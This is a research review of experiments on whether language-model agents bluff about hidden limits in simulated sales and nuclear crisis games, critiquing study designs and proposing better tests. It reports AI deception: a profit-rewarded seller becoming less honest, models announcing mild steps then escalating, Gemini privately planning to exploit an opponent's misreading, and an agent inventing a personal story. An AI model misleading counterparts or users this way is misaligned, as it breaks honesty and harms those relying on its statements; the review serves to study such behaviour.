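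This explains why losing deals returned. When no profitable deal existed, the original 8B seller still made a deal in 4% of its negotiations with o3-mini, a model it never trained against. Imitation reduced this to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 6.5%. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

The reward is a less convincing explanation for the lost surplus. Three of the four agents in the table earned a smaller share of the surplus after reinforcement learning, even when failures are counted as zero, so closing more deals did not raise this part of their reward. The reward's points for valid commands and consistent offers may have influenced them more, or the training may have worked poorly. The result is weak evidence that a profit incentive makes agents more agreeable.

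In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a reward of zero for walking away and a negative reward for a losing deal. At first the buyer bid close to its limit. It soon learned to open much lower, and between the 12th and 20th rounds of training it often deadlocked with the seller. With further training it learned to make better concessions and arguments, and reached deals again while keeping more of the surplus.

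*Learning to Sell* (2026) reports a similar dip with a trained seller of the same size. The seller's deal rate fell over the first 20 steps of training, then recovered as it learned to make better counteroffers later in the conversation. Deadlock may therefore be temporary, occurring after an agent learns to demand more but before it learns when to concede. The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained might have recovered some of their lost deals in the same way, although they used a smaller model and different bargaining rules.

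The reward can also make walking away pointless. Tabacof and Joglekar gave their sellers a lower score for failing to agree than for accepting the worst possible contract. A seller trained this way should always prefer a bad deal to none, so a high deal rate would be weak evidence of whether an agent seeking profit would risk deadlock.

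## Do agents bluff about their resolve when disagreement means war?

In the sales experiments, agents that failed to agree kept what they had, whereas in a crisis, failing to agree means fighting. Researchers have also put language models into simulated crises, but these simulations test Fearon's explanation of war only if at least one side has private information about its strength or resolve.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

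In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

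Each model also declared what it intended to do, and Payne recorded this signal separately from the action. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne assigned each option a number, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A signal counted as matching the action if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched the signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
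|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The last column shows bluffs, where a leader threatened a harsher step than it took. Most of GPT-5.2's mismatches between what it announced and what it did were bluffs. Claude more often announced a mild step and took a harsher one, which is closer to Japan hiding its strength in 1904. Gemini did both about equally often.

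Payne thought Claude was building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Its signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, while 60 to 70% of its higher-level actions went further than it had announced. But Payne sorted the turns by the action taken, which would produce some of this pattern even if Claude's actions had varied at random around its signals, because the harshest actions would tend to be those that exceeded the signal.

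Some mismatches between signal and action were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. This happened 46 times. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign, rated 725, and chose it, but the program turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, in a passage about how the model exploited its reputation. If the table counts actions in the same way, accidents could explain as many as 46 of the roughly 105 cases in which a model went further than its signal. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from this mechanism.

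The signals also had little power to deceive because, according to Payne's description of the procedure, neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn, when it could also see the action. A false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move it described.

### Threats without retreat

Opponents seldom backed down. They de-escalated 25% of the time after an action on the nuclear part of the ladder, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and 27% of the time after an explicit threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that". We can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

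A model's record seems to have mattered more. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint, and then did. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models. As a deadline approached, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight games, some against opponents that had expected it to hold back again.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne found the lack of concessions alarming, but the rules gave the models little reason to make them. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so no concession could lead to a settlement that left both better off, whereas in Fearon's model there is always a division that both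 sides prefer to war. In some scenarios, the leaders were also warned that backing down would lead to a series of further losses.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. The evidence is three games in which a model played itself. Two Claude leaders considered each other highly credible and reached the nuclear rungs by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But two GPT-5.2 leaders also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Two Gemini leaders did not find each other credible, yet they reached the nuclear rungs on the first turn. The claim therefore rests mainly on the Claude game, and the three pairs played different scenarios. It is still plausible that credibility brings peace only when each side believes the other will show restraint.

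### What Payne's leaders could hide

Payne did not give the leaders a secret level of resolve. Each had a fixed profile that included its tolerance for risk, and the other side received a broadly correct intelligence assessment. For example, Premier Beta's profile listed a high tolerance for risk, and President Alpha's briefing called it "dangerously high". The models also had tendencies of their own that their opponents had to discover, but Payne did not assign these, so a claim of resolve can't be checked against a true value.

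Only the side that suffered an accident knew that the escalation was unintended. The prompts invited leaders to consider revealing this, but none did. An explanation might not have helped, because a leader that had escalated on purpose could have offered the same excuse. Saying nothing could also be useful, and the closest the simulation comes to a bluff about resolve required only silence. After one accident, Gemini noted privately that its opponent now probably thought it "more risk-prone than I actually am", and planned to take advantage of this.

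Escalation can also depend on factors unrelated to incentives, such as language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. Launch recommendations fell from 93% with English reasoning to 37% with Japanese. The strategic situation was the same in both cases, so a high rate of escalation is weak evidence that a model has calculated the gains from escalating.

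### War when both sides know the payoffs

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes for both agents. From best to worst, they are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

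GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model played 320 games, 80 under each of four conditions. Every game could last up to ten periods, but the agents knew this only in the third condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
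| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Private information can't explain these wars, because both agents know the full ranking of outcomes and neither has private knowledge of its own strength, its resolve or what it would lose in a war. They are uncertain only about what the other will do. An agent that expects an attack does better to attack too, and GPT-5 often reasoned that attacking would at least spare it the worst outcome. Attacking is also better if the other agent does nothing, because that brings the best outcome. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, since neither agent can bind itself not to attack.

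The prompt doesn't specify whether the benefits of peace add up from one period to the next. An agent that assumes they do has a reason to wait, while one that considers only the current period should always attack. This ambiguity may explain some of the large differences between models. The Sonnet model started no wars in the basic game.

Telling the agents how long the game would last led to war in every game. The tenth period is the last, so there is no future peace to protect and both agents should attack. If both will attack then regardless of what happens in the ninth period, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the same logic applies to every earlier period. Several agents explicitly reasoned this way. More information therefore led to more conflict, as in the auctions described earlier, though for a different reason.

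Letting the agents exchange messages seems to have prevented many wars, but not through the content of the messages. First-period wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them, even though an agent could not read the other's message until the second period. The most likely explanation is that knowing they could communicate, or writing a message for the other side to read, made the agents more cooperative. Reading the messages could have prevented very few wars, because nearly all wars began in the first period. Among the games still at peace after that period, war broke out later in one of 29 without messages and one of 47 with them.

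Some agents used their messages to try to solve the commitment problem. In one game, GPT-5 promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Nothing enforced the promise, and an agent planning a surprise attack could have made the same one.

### Does the content of a message matter?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested this more directly with four small open models. Each pair of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, and both knew the payoffs. One of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranks outcomes in the same order as Chupilkin's game. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before acting in each round.

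The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this from 63.8% to 18.9%. Much of the drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages tended to alternate between the two actions every round, even in games where this lost them points. Messages also made the agents more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% without.

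Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with messages, changing only the latest message, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its presence. In some replays they substituted irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", either as plain text or labeled as a message from the partner. The table shows how much each version reduced the expected rate of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

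| Model | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text, unlabeled | Irrelevant text, labeled as the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

In all four models, a real message from the partner led to steadier play than nonsense with the same label, but partly because the nonsense made play less steady. Compared with no message, the partner's real words steadied play only in Qwen and Falcon, and in Falcon unlabeled nonsense worked just as well. So there is good evidence only in Qwen that what the partner said steadied the next move.

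The replays measure only the immediate effect of the latest message. Over a whole game, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, so its earlier messages, or the actions that followed them, must have mattered. The study measured how steadily agents acted, not whether they told the truth. Both sides knew the payoffs, so the agents had no hidden resolve to lie about.

### The missing crisis experiment

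In the sales experiments, agents with hidden limits usually reached a deal, but agents in Chupilkin's basic game fought in most games even though they had no private information. Models can therefore go to war without any private information, so a high rate of war in a simulation is not evidence that they were bluffing. The messaging results should be read with similar caution, because cheap talk can change what agents do even when they learn nothing about each other from it.

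None of these four studies combines a secret about resolve with something to bargain over. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents have the secret but no prize to divide and no way to settle. Each agent receives a random number from 1 to 6 and claims a number that may be higher. An agent gains 4 points for catching a false claim and loses 4 for being caught in one. In the equilibrium that the paper calculates, agents with a 1 or a 2 bluff, while those with high numbers tell the truth.

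No experiment has yet staged a crisis with a divisible prize and a cost of fighting that the program draws at random and reveals to only one side. The informed side could send a message about its resolve, the other side would demand a share of the prize, and the informed side would accept or fight. Researchers could then compare each message with the true cost and see whether the message changed the demand. Repeating the same crises with the cost revealed to both sides would show how many of the wars were due to private information. Chupilkin lists games with private information about resolve among the natural next steps.

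## What can these experiments show about incentives to misrepresent, and what can they not?

Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 tells a buyer that it can't go below 55. Researchers who assigned the cost know that the claim is false, but they can't tell from the claim alone why the seller made it. The seller may have responded to the incentive to get a higher price, repeated something that sellers often say, or followed advice in its prompt. Whether an experiment can separate these explanations depends on its design, which varies considerably among the main sale experiments.

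| | Do the possible limits overlap? | Do the agents know that a deal exists? | Tactical advice in the prompt | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | No, they only meet | Yes | No instruction to lie | A copy of the same model |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Yes | No | Open aggressively | Every model in the tournament, including itself |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Yes | Only under coarse or full disclosure | None beyond maximizing one's own payoff | Usually a copy of the same model |
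| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | None, by the researchers' account | A fixed program |

In all four, delay did not reduce the value of a deal, and agents could not check each other's claims unless the researchers disclosed the limits. Liang and Xu made delay costly, but a profitable contract always existed in their game. So none of the five experiments combines costly delay with real doubt about whether a deal is possible.

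### High deal rates where failure was unlikely

Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the price limits so that, for each product, one price was acceptable to every possible buyer and seller. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore doesn't predict any lost deals in their experiment, so a deal rate near 100% doesn't contradict it.

The design is still useful for studying honesty, because the price divides the surplus even when a deal is certain, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate. The rules also allowed negotiations to fail. In the earlier war example, A could have proposed a division that every type of B would have accepted, but it chose to gamble on a better one. The high deal rates are therefore weak evidence that these models seldom gamble in this way.

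The sale that Erdogan and colleagues designed is a better test of whether hidden information causes deadlock. The prompt implied that half of all pairs would have no profitable deal, but the researchers played only profitable ones. The results can still be compared with theory, because the agents had the same information as they would have had if every pair had been played. The researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with a thin, medium and large surplus, which is close to the 34%, 34% and 32% that random draws would have produced.

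Coarse disclosure, which tells both agents that a profitable price exists, fits the theorem less well because the theorem requires the seller's cost and the buyer's value to be independent. With this disclosure, a seller with a cost of 80 can rule out every buyer with a value below 80. The least informed agents are therefore the right ones to compare with theory, but most published comparisons start from coarse disclosure.

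### When the prompt supplies the tactic

The advice to open aggressively can't fully explain the opening prices in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, because all five models received it and o3 still asked for far more than the rest. To find out how much the advice contributed overall, the researchers would have to run the tournament without it.

Erdogan and colleagues gave more tactical guidance in their swap experiment than in the sale. In the prompt, they told the agent that its own utility was its "sole objective" and that it should not accept a trade merely because the trade was profitable, but should prefer a better counteroffer if the other side seemed likely to accept one. They also told it that statements in the conversation were "voluntary and unverified", which comes close to telling an agent that it can lie without being caught.

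These instructions probably explain some of the greedy counteroffers in the swaps. They don't explain why GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many when it knew the other side's exact values, because the instructions were the same in both conditions. Such a comparison is much better evidence than a high rate of a behavior in a single condition.

The rules of a game can also produce a pattern that looks like a strategy. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a price limit and say they left the rest of the agents' behavior to emerge. But they did not allow agents to withdraw concessions, so the steady movement toward the other side in their data is partly a result of the rules.

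### Scripts learned from text

The text used to train language models contains a great deal of haggling, in which sellers open high, complain about their costs and announce "final" prices that they later change. A model that continued such a conversation in the usual way would exaggerate in the direction that theory predicts, even if its payoff had no effect on its output.

Some misleading statements look more like habit than calculation. Erdogan and colleagues describe a swap between two GPT-5.1 agents that knew each other's exact values. One agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer would have raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent could check this with simple arithmetic. It objected, and they settled on a more even trade. The first agent had little reason to expect the claim to succeed, though a calculating agent might still have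 tried it because there was no penalty for doing so.

Taylor and Bergen's results are evidence against a fixed script, since most of their models lied more when a lie could still affect the opponent's choice. However, their game was not a negotiation over a hidden limit, and the informed sellers in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not make higher opening offers when they had a better chance of misleading the buyer.

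To test whether a seller is responding to its incentives or following a script, experimenters can change the payoff and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Suppose a seller earns p − 40 from a sale at price p in one version of the prompt and 100 − p in another, so that in the second version it earns more by selling at a lower price. A seller that responds to its payoff should then ask for as little as possible, while one that follows a script will still open with a high price and talk about its costs.

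This test is crude because the buyer and seller in the second version both want a low price and have nothing to bargain over. It would detect a model that ignored its payoff altogether, but not one that had learned a more flexible script, such as "ask for less when you badly need a deal". If a script follows the payoffs in every tested situation, it may make little practical difference whether we call it a script. The distinction does matter when the model meets a situation unlike anything in its training data.

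### Whether an assigned payoff works as an incentive

A language-model agent receives nothing when the program records a profit of 15. It has only an instruction to make that number as large as possible, whereas economists who give people artificial values in a laboratory can pay them for doing well.

Agents do not always pursue the goals their prompts give them. In Bergemann and colleagues' formal game, a losing deal has a payoff of minus infinity, yet GPT-4.1 sold below cost to o3 in more than a tenth of the cases where no profitable deal existed. In the sale that Erdogan and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing deal 13 times. In 11 of those cases, it had worked out its payoff correctly and its written reasoning recommended rejecting the offer. We therefore can't assume that an agent wants what its prompt tells it to want.

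A user who has an agent bargain on their behalf will typically give it a limit and ask it to get a good price, much as the researchers did. The experiments are therefore informative about how such agents behave under instructions, but less so about how a system with goals of its own would behave. Such a system would be closer to the governments in Fearon's theory.

Training avoids part of the problem because the reward changes the model itself. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for profit, it became less honest, although the reward did not measure honesty. This is good evidence that rewarding profit can select for misleading behavior. It doesn't establish that the trained agent misleads because lying increases its profit in the negotiation at hand, since training may have given it a new habit. Researchers could test this by checking whether the agent makes the same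 false claims to an opponent that already knows the agent's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran such negotiations but did not grade them for honesty.

### Agents that never meet again

The agents in these sales had no memory of earlier negotiations and no reason to expect later ones. A real seller who lies about her costs may lose a regular customer who finds out. She might also turn down a profitable offer to build a reputation for toughness, so that future buyers believe her when she refuses. One-shot experiments could therefore overstate how much agents would lie in a lasting relationship and understate how often they would refuse profitable offers.

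One-shot games are a fair place to start, because the theory being tested is mostly about single encounters and many online sales are between strangers. But copies of the same model behave similarly, so buyers might learn to distrust all of them after a few bad experiences with one. A model could then have a reputation even if no buyer ever dealt with two of its copies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried letting agents adapt to earlier negotiations but found it too expensive at scale.

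### Unreliable graders and short-lived models

Honesty scores depend on which model assigns them, and graders disagree more about single conversations than about averages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared three graders on 66 conversations with sellers running on Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2 ranked the conversations fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.54. Scores from the main grader, GPT-5.2, had almost no correlation with those from either of the others. Opus 4.7 still had the lowest average score under both GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, but GPT-5.2 may have misjudged which conversations were dishonest.

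A model's honesty grade can also change when only its opponent changes. After the researchers trained a seller with CISPO, the untrained buyer's grade rose by 0.16 to 0.20. The buyer may have behaved differently toward a harder bargainer, or GPT-5.2 may have graded it more leniently by comparison with the seller. Either way, a difference of 0.2 between two models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ. The trained seller's own grade fell by 0.72 or more, which is too large a drop to dismiss for this reason.

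When a claim contains a number, a program can replace the grader by comparing the limit an agent states with its true limit and recording the difference. If each agent had to enter its claimed limit in a separate field, the program could do this for every negotiation. It would miss hints and misleading arguments, but its results would not depend on what a grader counts as a lie.

A harder problem is that models change quickly. Miceli-Barone, Bergemann and Erdogan and their colleagues all published sale experiments in 2026, but the only bargaining model used in more than one group's experiments was Qwen3-8B, which the first two groups used for training. When the results for the other models differ, we can't tell whether the models or the designs are responsible. Erdogan and colleagues also asked every model to use little reasoning, and more reasoning might have changed the results. Even models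 released together can respond in opposite ways. In the swaps, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains but raised those of GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0% of the maximum.

A particular model's deal rate or honesty score may therefore be out of date within months. Comparative findings that hold across many models, such as that disclosure helps most when the surplus is thin, are more likely to last. Researchers can also rerun a good design on each new generation of models at modest cost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues estimate that they spent about $2,000 on commercial models for their whole project.

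### A test with exact predictions

A stronger test would change the incentive by a known amount and compare the agents' response with the one theory predicts. The sale that Erdogan and colleagues used, in which costs and values are equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, is a good starting point. Each agent would send one message that includes a claimed limit, then submit one offer under the sealed-bid rules described earlier.

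In the equilibrium worked out earlier for those rules, the agents lose every deal with a surplus below 20, which is a quarter of the width of the range. For example, a seller with a cost of 55 and a buyer with a value of 65 have a surplus of 10, so they lose the deal. The table shows their equilibrium offers in three versions of the game.

| What the prompt tells both agents | Seller's asking price | Buyer's bid | Result |
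|---|---|---|---|
| Limits run from 20 to 100; no deal costs nothing | 63.3 | 56.7 | No deal |
| Limits run from 50 to 70; no deal costs nothing | 58.3 | 61.7 | Deal at 60 |
| Limits run from 20 to 100; no deal costs each side 10 | 58.3 | 61.7 | Deal at 60 |

Narrowing the range gives the bargainers less room to exaggerate, and they now lose only deals with a surplus below 5. The penalty has the same effect, because a seller that will lose 10 without a deal prefers any price above 45 to no agreement, and the buyer prefers any price below 75. The penalty also makes the sale more like a conflict, because failing to agree leaves both sides worse off than when they started.

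Suppose the seller follows a script and always asks for 15% more than its cost. It will ask for 63.25 in all three versions. That is almost exactly the equilibrium price in the first version, so an experiment with only that version would make the seller look rational.

A third kind of agent might open near the top of whatever range it sees, somewhat as the uninformed sellers did in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Such an agent would ask for less when the range narrowed, so the second version alone can't distinguish it from an agent that weighs its payoff. The penalty can distinguish them because it leaves the range unchanged. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also suggest varying the width of the range in future work.

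Every prompt should use the same wording, including the sentence "If you do not reach a deal, you each lose X", with X set to 0 in the versions without a penalty. Otherwise an agent might become more agreeable just because the prompt mentions a loss. The researchers could also raise X gradually. In equilibrium, each 2-point increase in the penalty lowers the asking price by 1 point and raises the bid by 1 point, up to a penalty of about 13. It would be hard to attribute a response of that size to a general tendency to soften when a deal seems urgent.

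The researchers would not have to mislead the agents about the range either. About one in sixteen pairs from the wide range has both limits between 50 and 70, so they could compare those pairs with similar ones from the narrow range.

To test false statements as well as offers, the researchers could add a check on the claimed limit. They would state in the prompt that a program checks the claim and that the buyer sees the result either *before* or *after* bidding, depending on the version. The two versions would differ by only one word, but a lie could raise the bid only if the buyer sees the result after bidding.

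| Seller | Result shown before the bid | Result shown after the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to its payoff | Stops making false claims | Exaggerates its cost |
| Follows a haggling script | Exaggerates its cost | Exaggerates its cost |
| Becomes honest whenever someone is checking | Honest | Honest |

The buyer in this part of the test should be a program. A fully rational buyer would ignore any claim it couldn't check in time, so the seller would gain nothing by lying. The researchers could instead program the buyer to raise its bid somewhat when the seller claims a higher cost, and tell the seller about this rule. They should count false claims here rather than deals, because disclosure can lead to incompatible demands, as it did in the auctions.

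Other equilibria exist, so agents that don't match the numbers in the first table may still be responding to their incentives. The direction of the change is more informative. Earlier results suggest that the agents might well move in the right direction but not far enough. Liang and Xu's agents hurried a little when delay became costly, but much less than theory predicts.

### Hidden values that belong to real people

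All of these experiments use invented limits, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used the wishes of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and the prices they had in mind. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled with each other on the company's messaging system, and the employees could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

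The project provides little evidence about whether agents would bluff on behalf of real people, since Anthropic did not grade their honesty. The agents also had little incentive to bluff, because the participants were colleagues, Anthropic provided the budget, and the company says it did not make the market especially competitive. One buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike, then bought one for $65 after the seller had asked for $75. The agent lost little by revealing this, because every agent had the same budget.

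We also can't tell how many deals the agents missed. More than 500 items were on offer, and most did not sell, but nobody recorded what each one was worth to every possible buyer. An item may have gone unsold because the bargaining deadlocked or because nobody wanted it.

The project provides some evidence about scripts. One agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog was free, so the false claim could not have won a better price, but researchers who counted every false statement as misrepresentation would have included it.

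Tactical instructions made surprisingly little difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no clear effect after adjusting for this. The model mattered more, with Claude Opus 4.5 selling the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. These results make it somewhat less likely that prompt advice explains the results of other experiments, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between prompts when every agent ran on the same model.

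Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent understood their preferences. The agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 from random guessing. Anthropic considered this good for such a short conversation, but the agents still knew too little about their participants. This was the main reason the market fell short, since the agents traded well with what they knew.

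Theories of bargaining with private information usually assume that each side knows its own limit, and the sale experiments ensure this by stating the limit in the prompt. An agent acting for a real person may not know that person's limit. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. If the buyer's agent has been told only about the $500, it will refuse an offer of $600 and tell the seller that it can't go above $500. The statement is false and the deal fails, even though the agent has not tried to mislead anyone.

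To distinguish a bluff from an honest mistake, researchers would need to record the person's real limit, what the agent believes that limit is, and the limit the agent claims. The gap between the real limit and the agent's belief measures ignorance, while the gap between the agent's belief and its claim measures misrepresentation. When researchers assign the values, the agent normally knows the correct limit. This makes misrepresentation easier to isolate but doesn't show how much it matters compared with ignorance. Ignorance was the larger problem in Project Swap, but the participants were giving their books away and had little to gain from a bluff.
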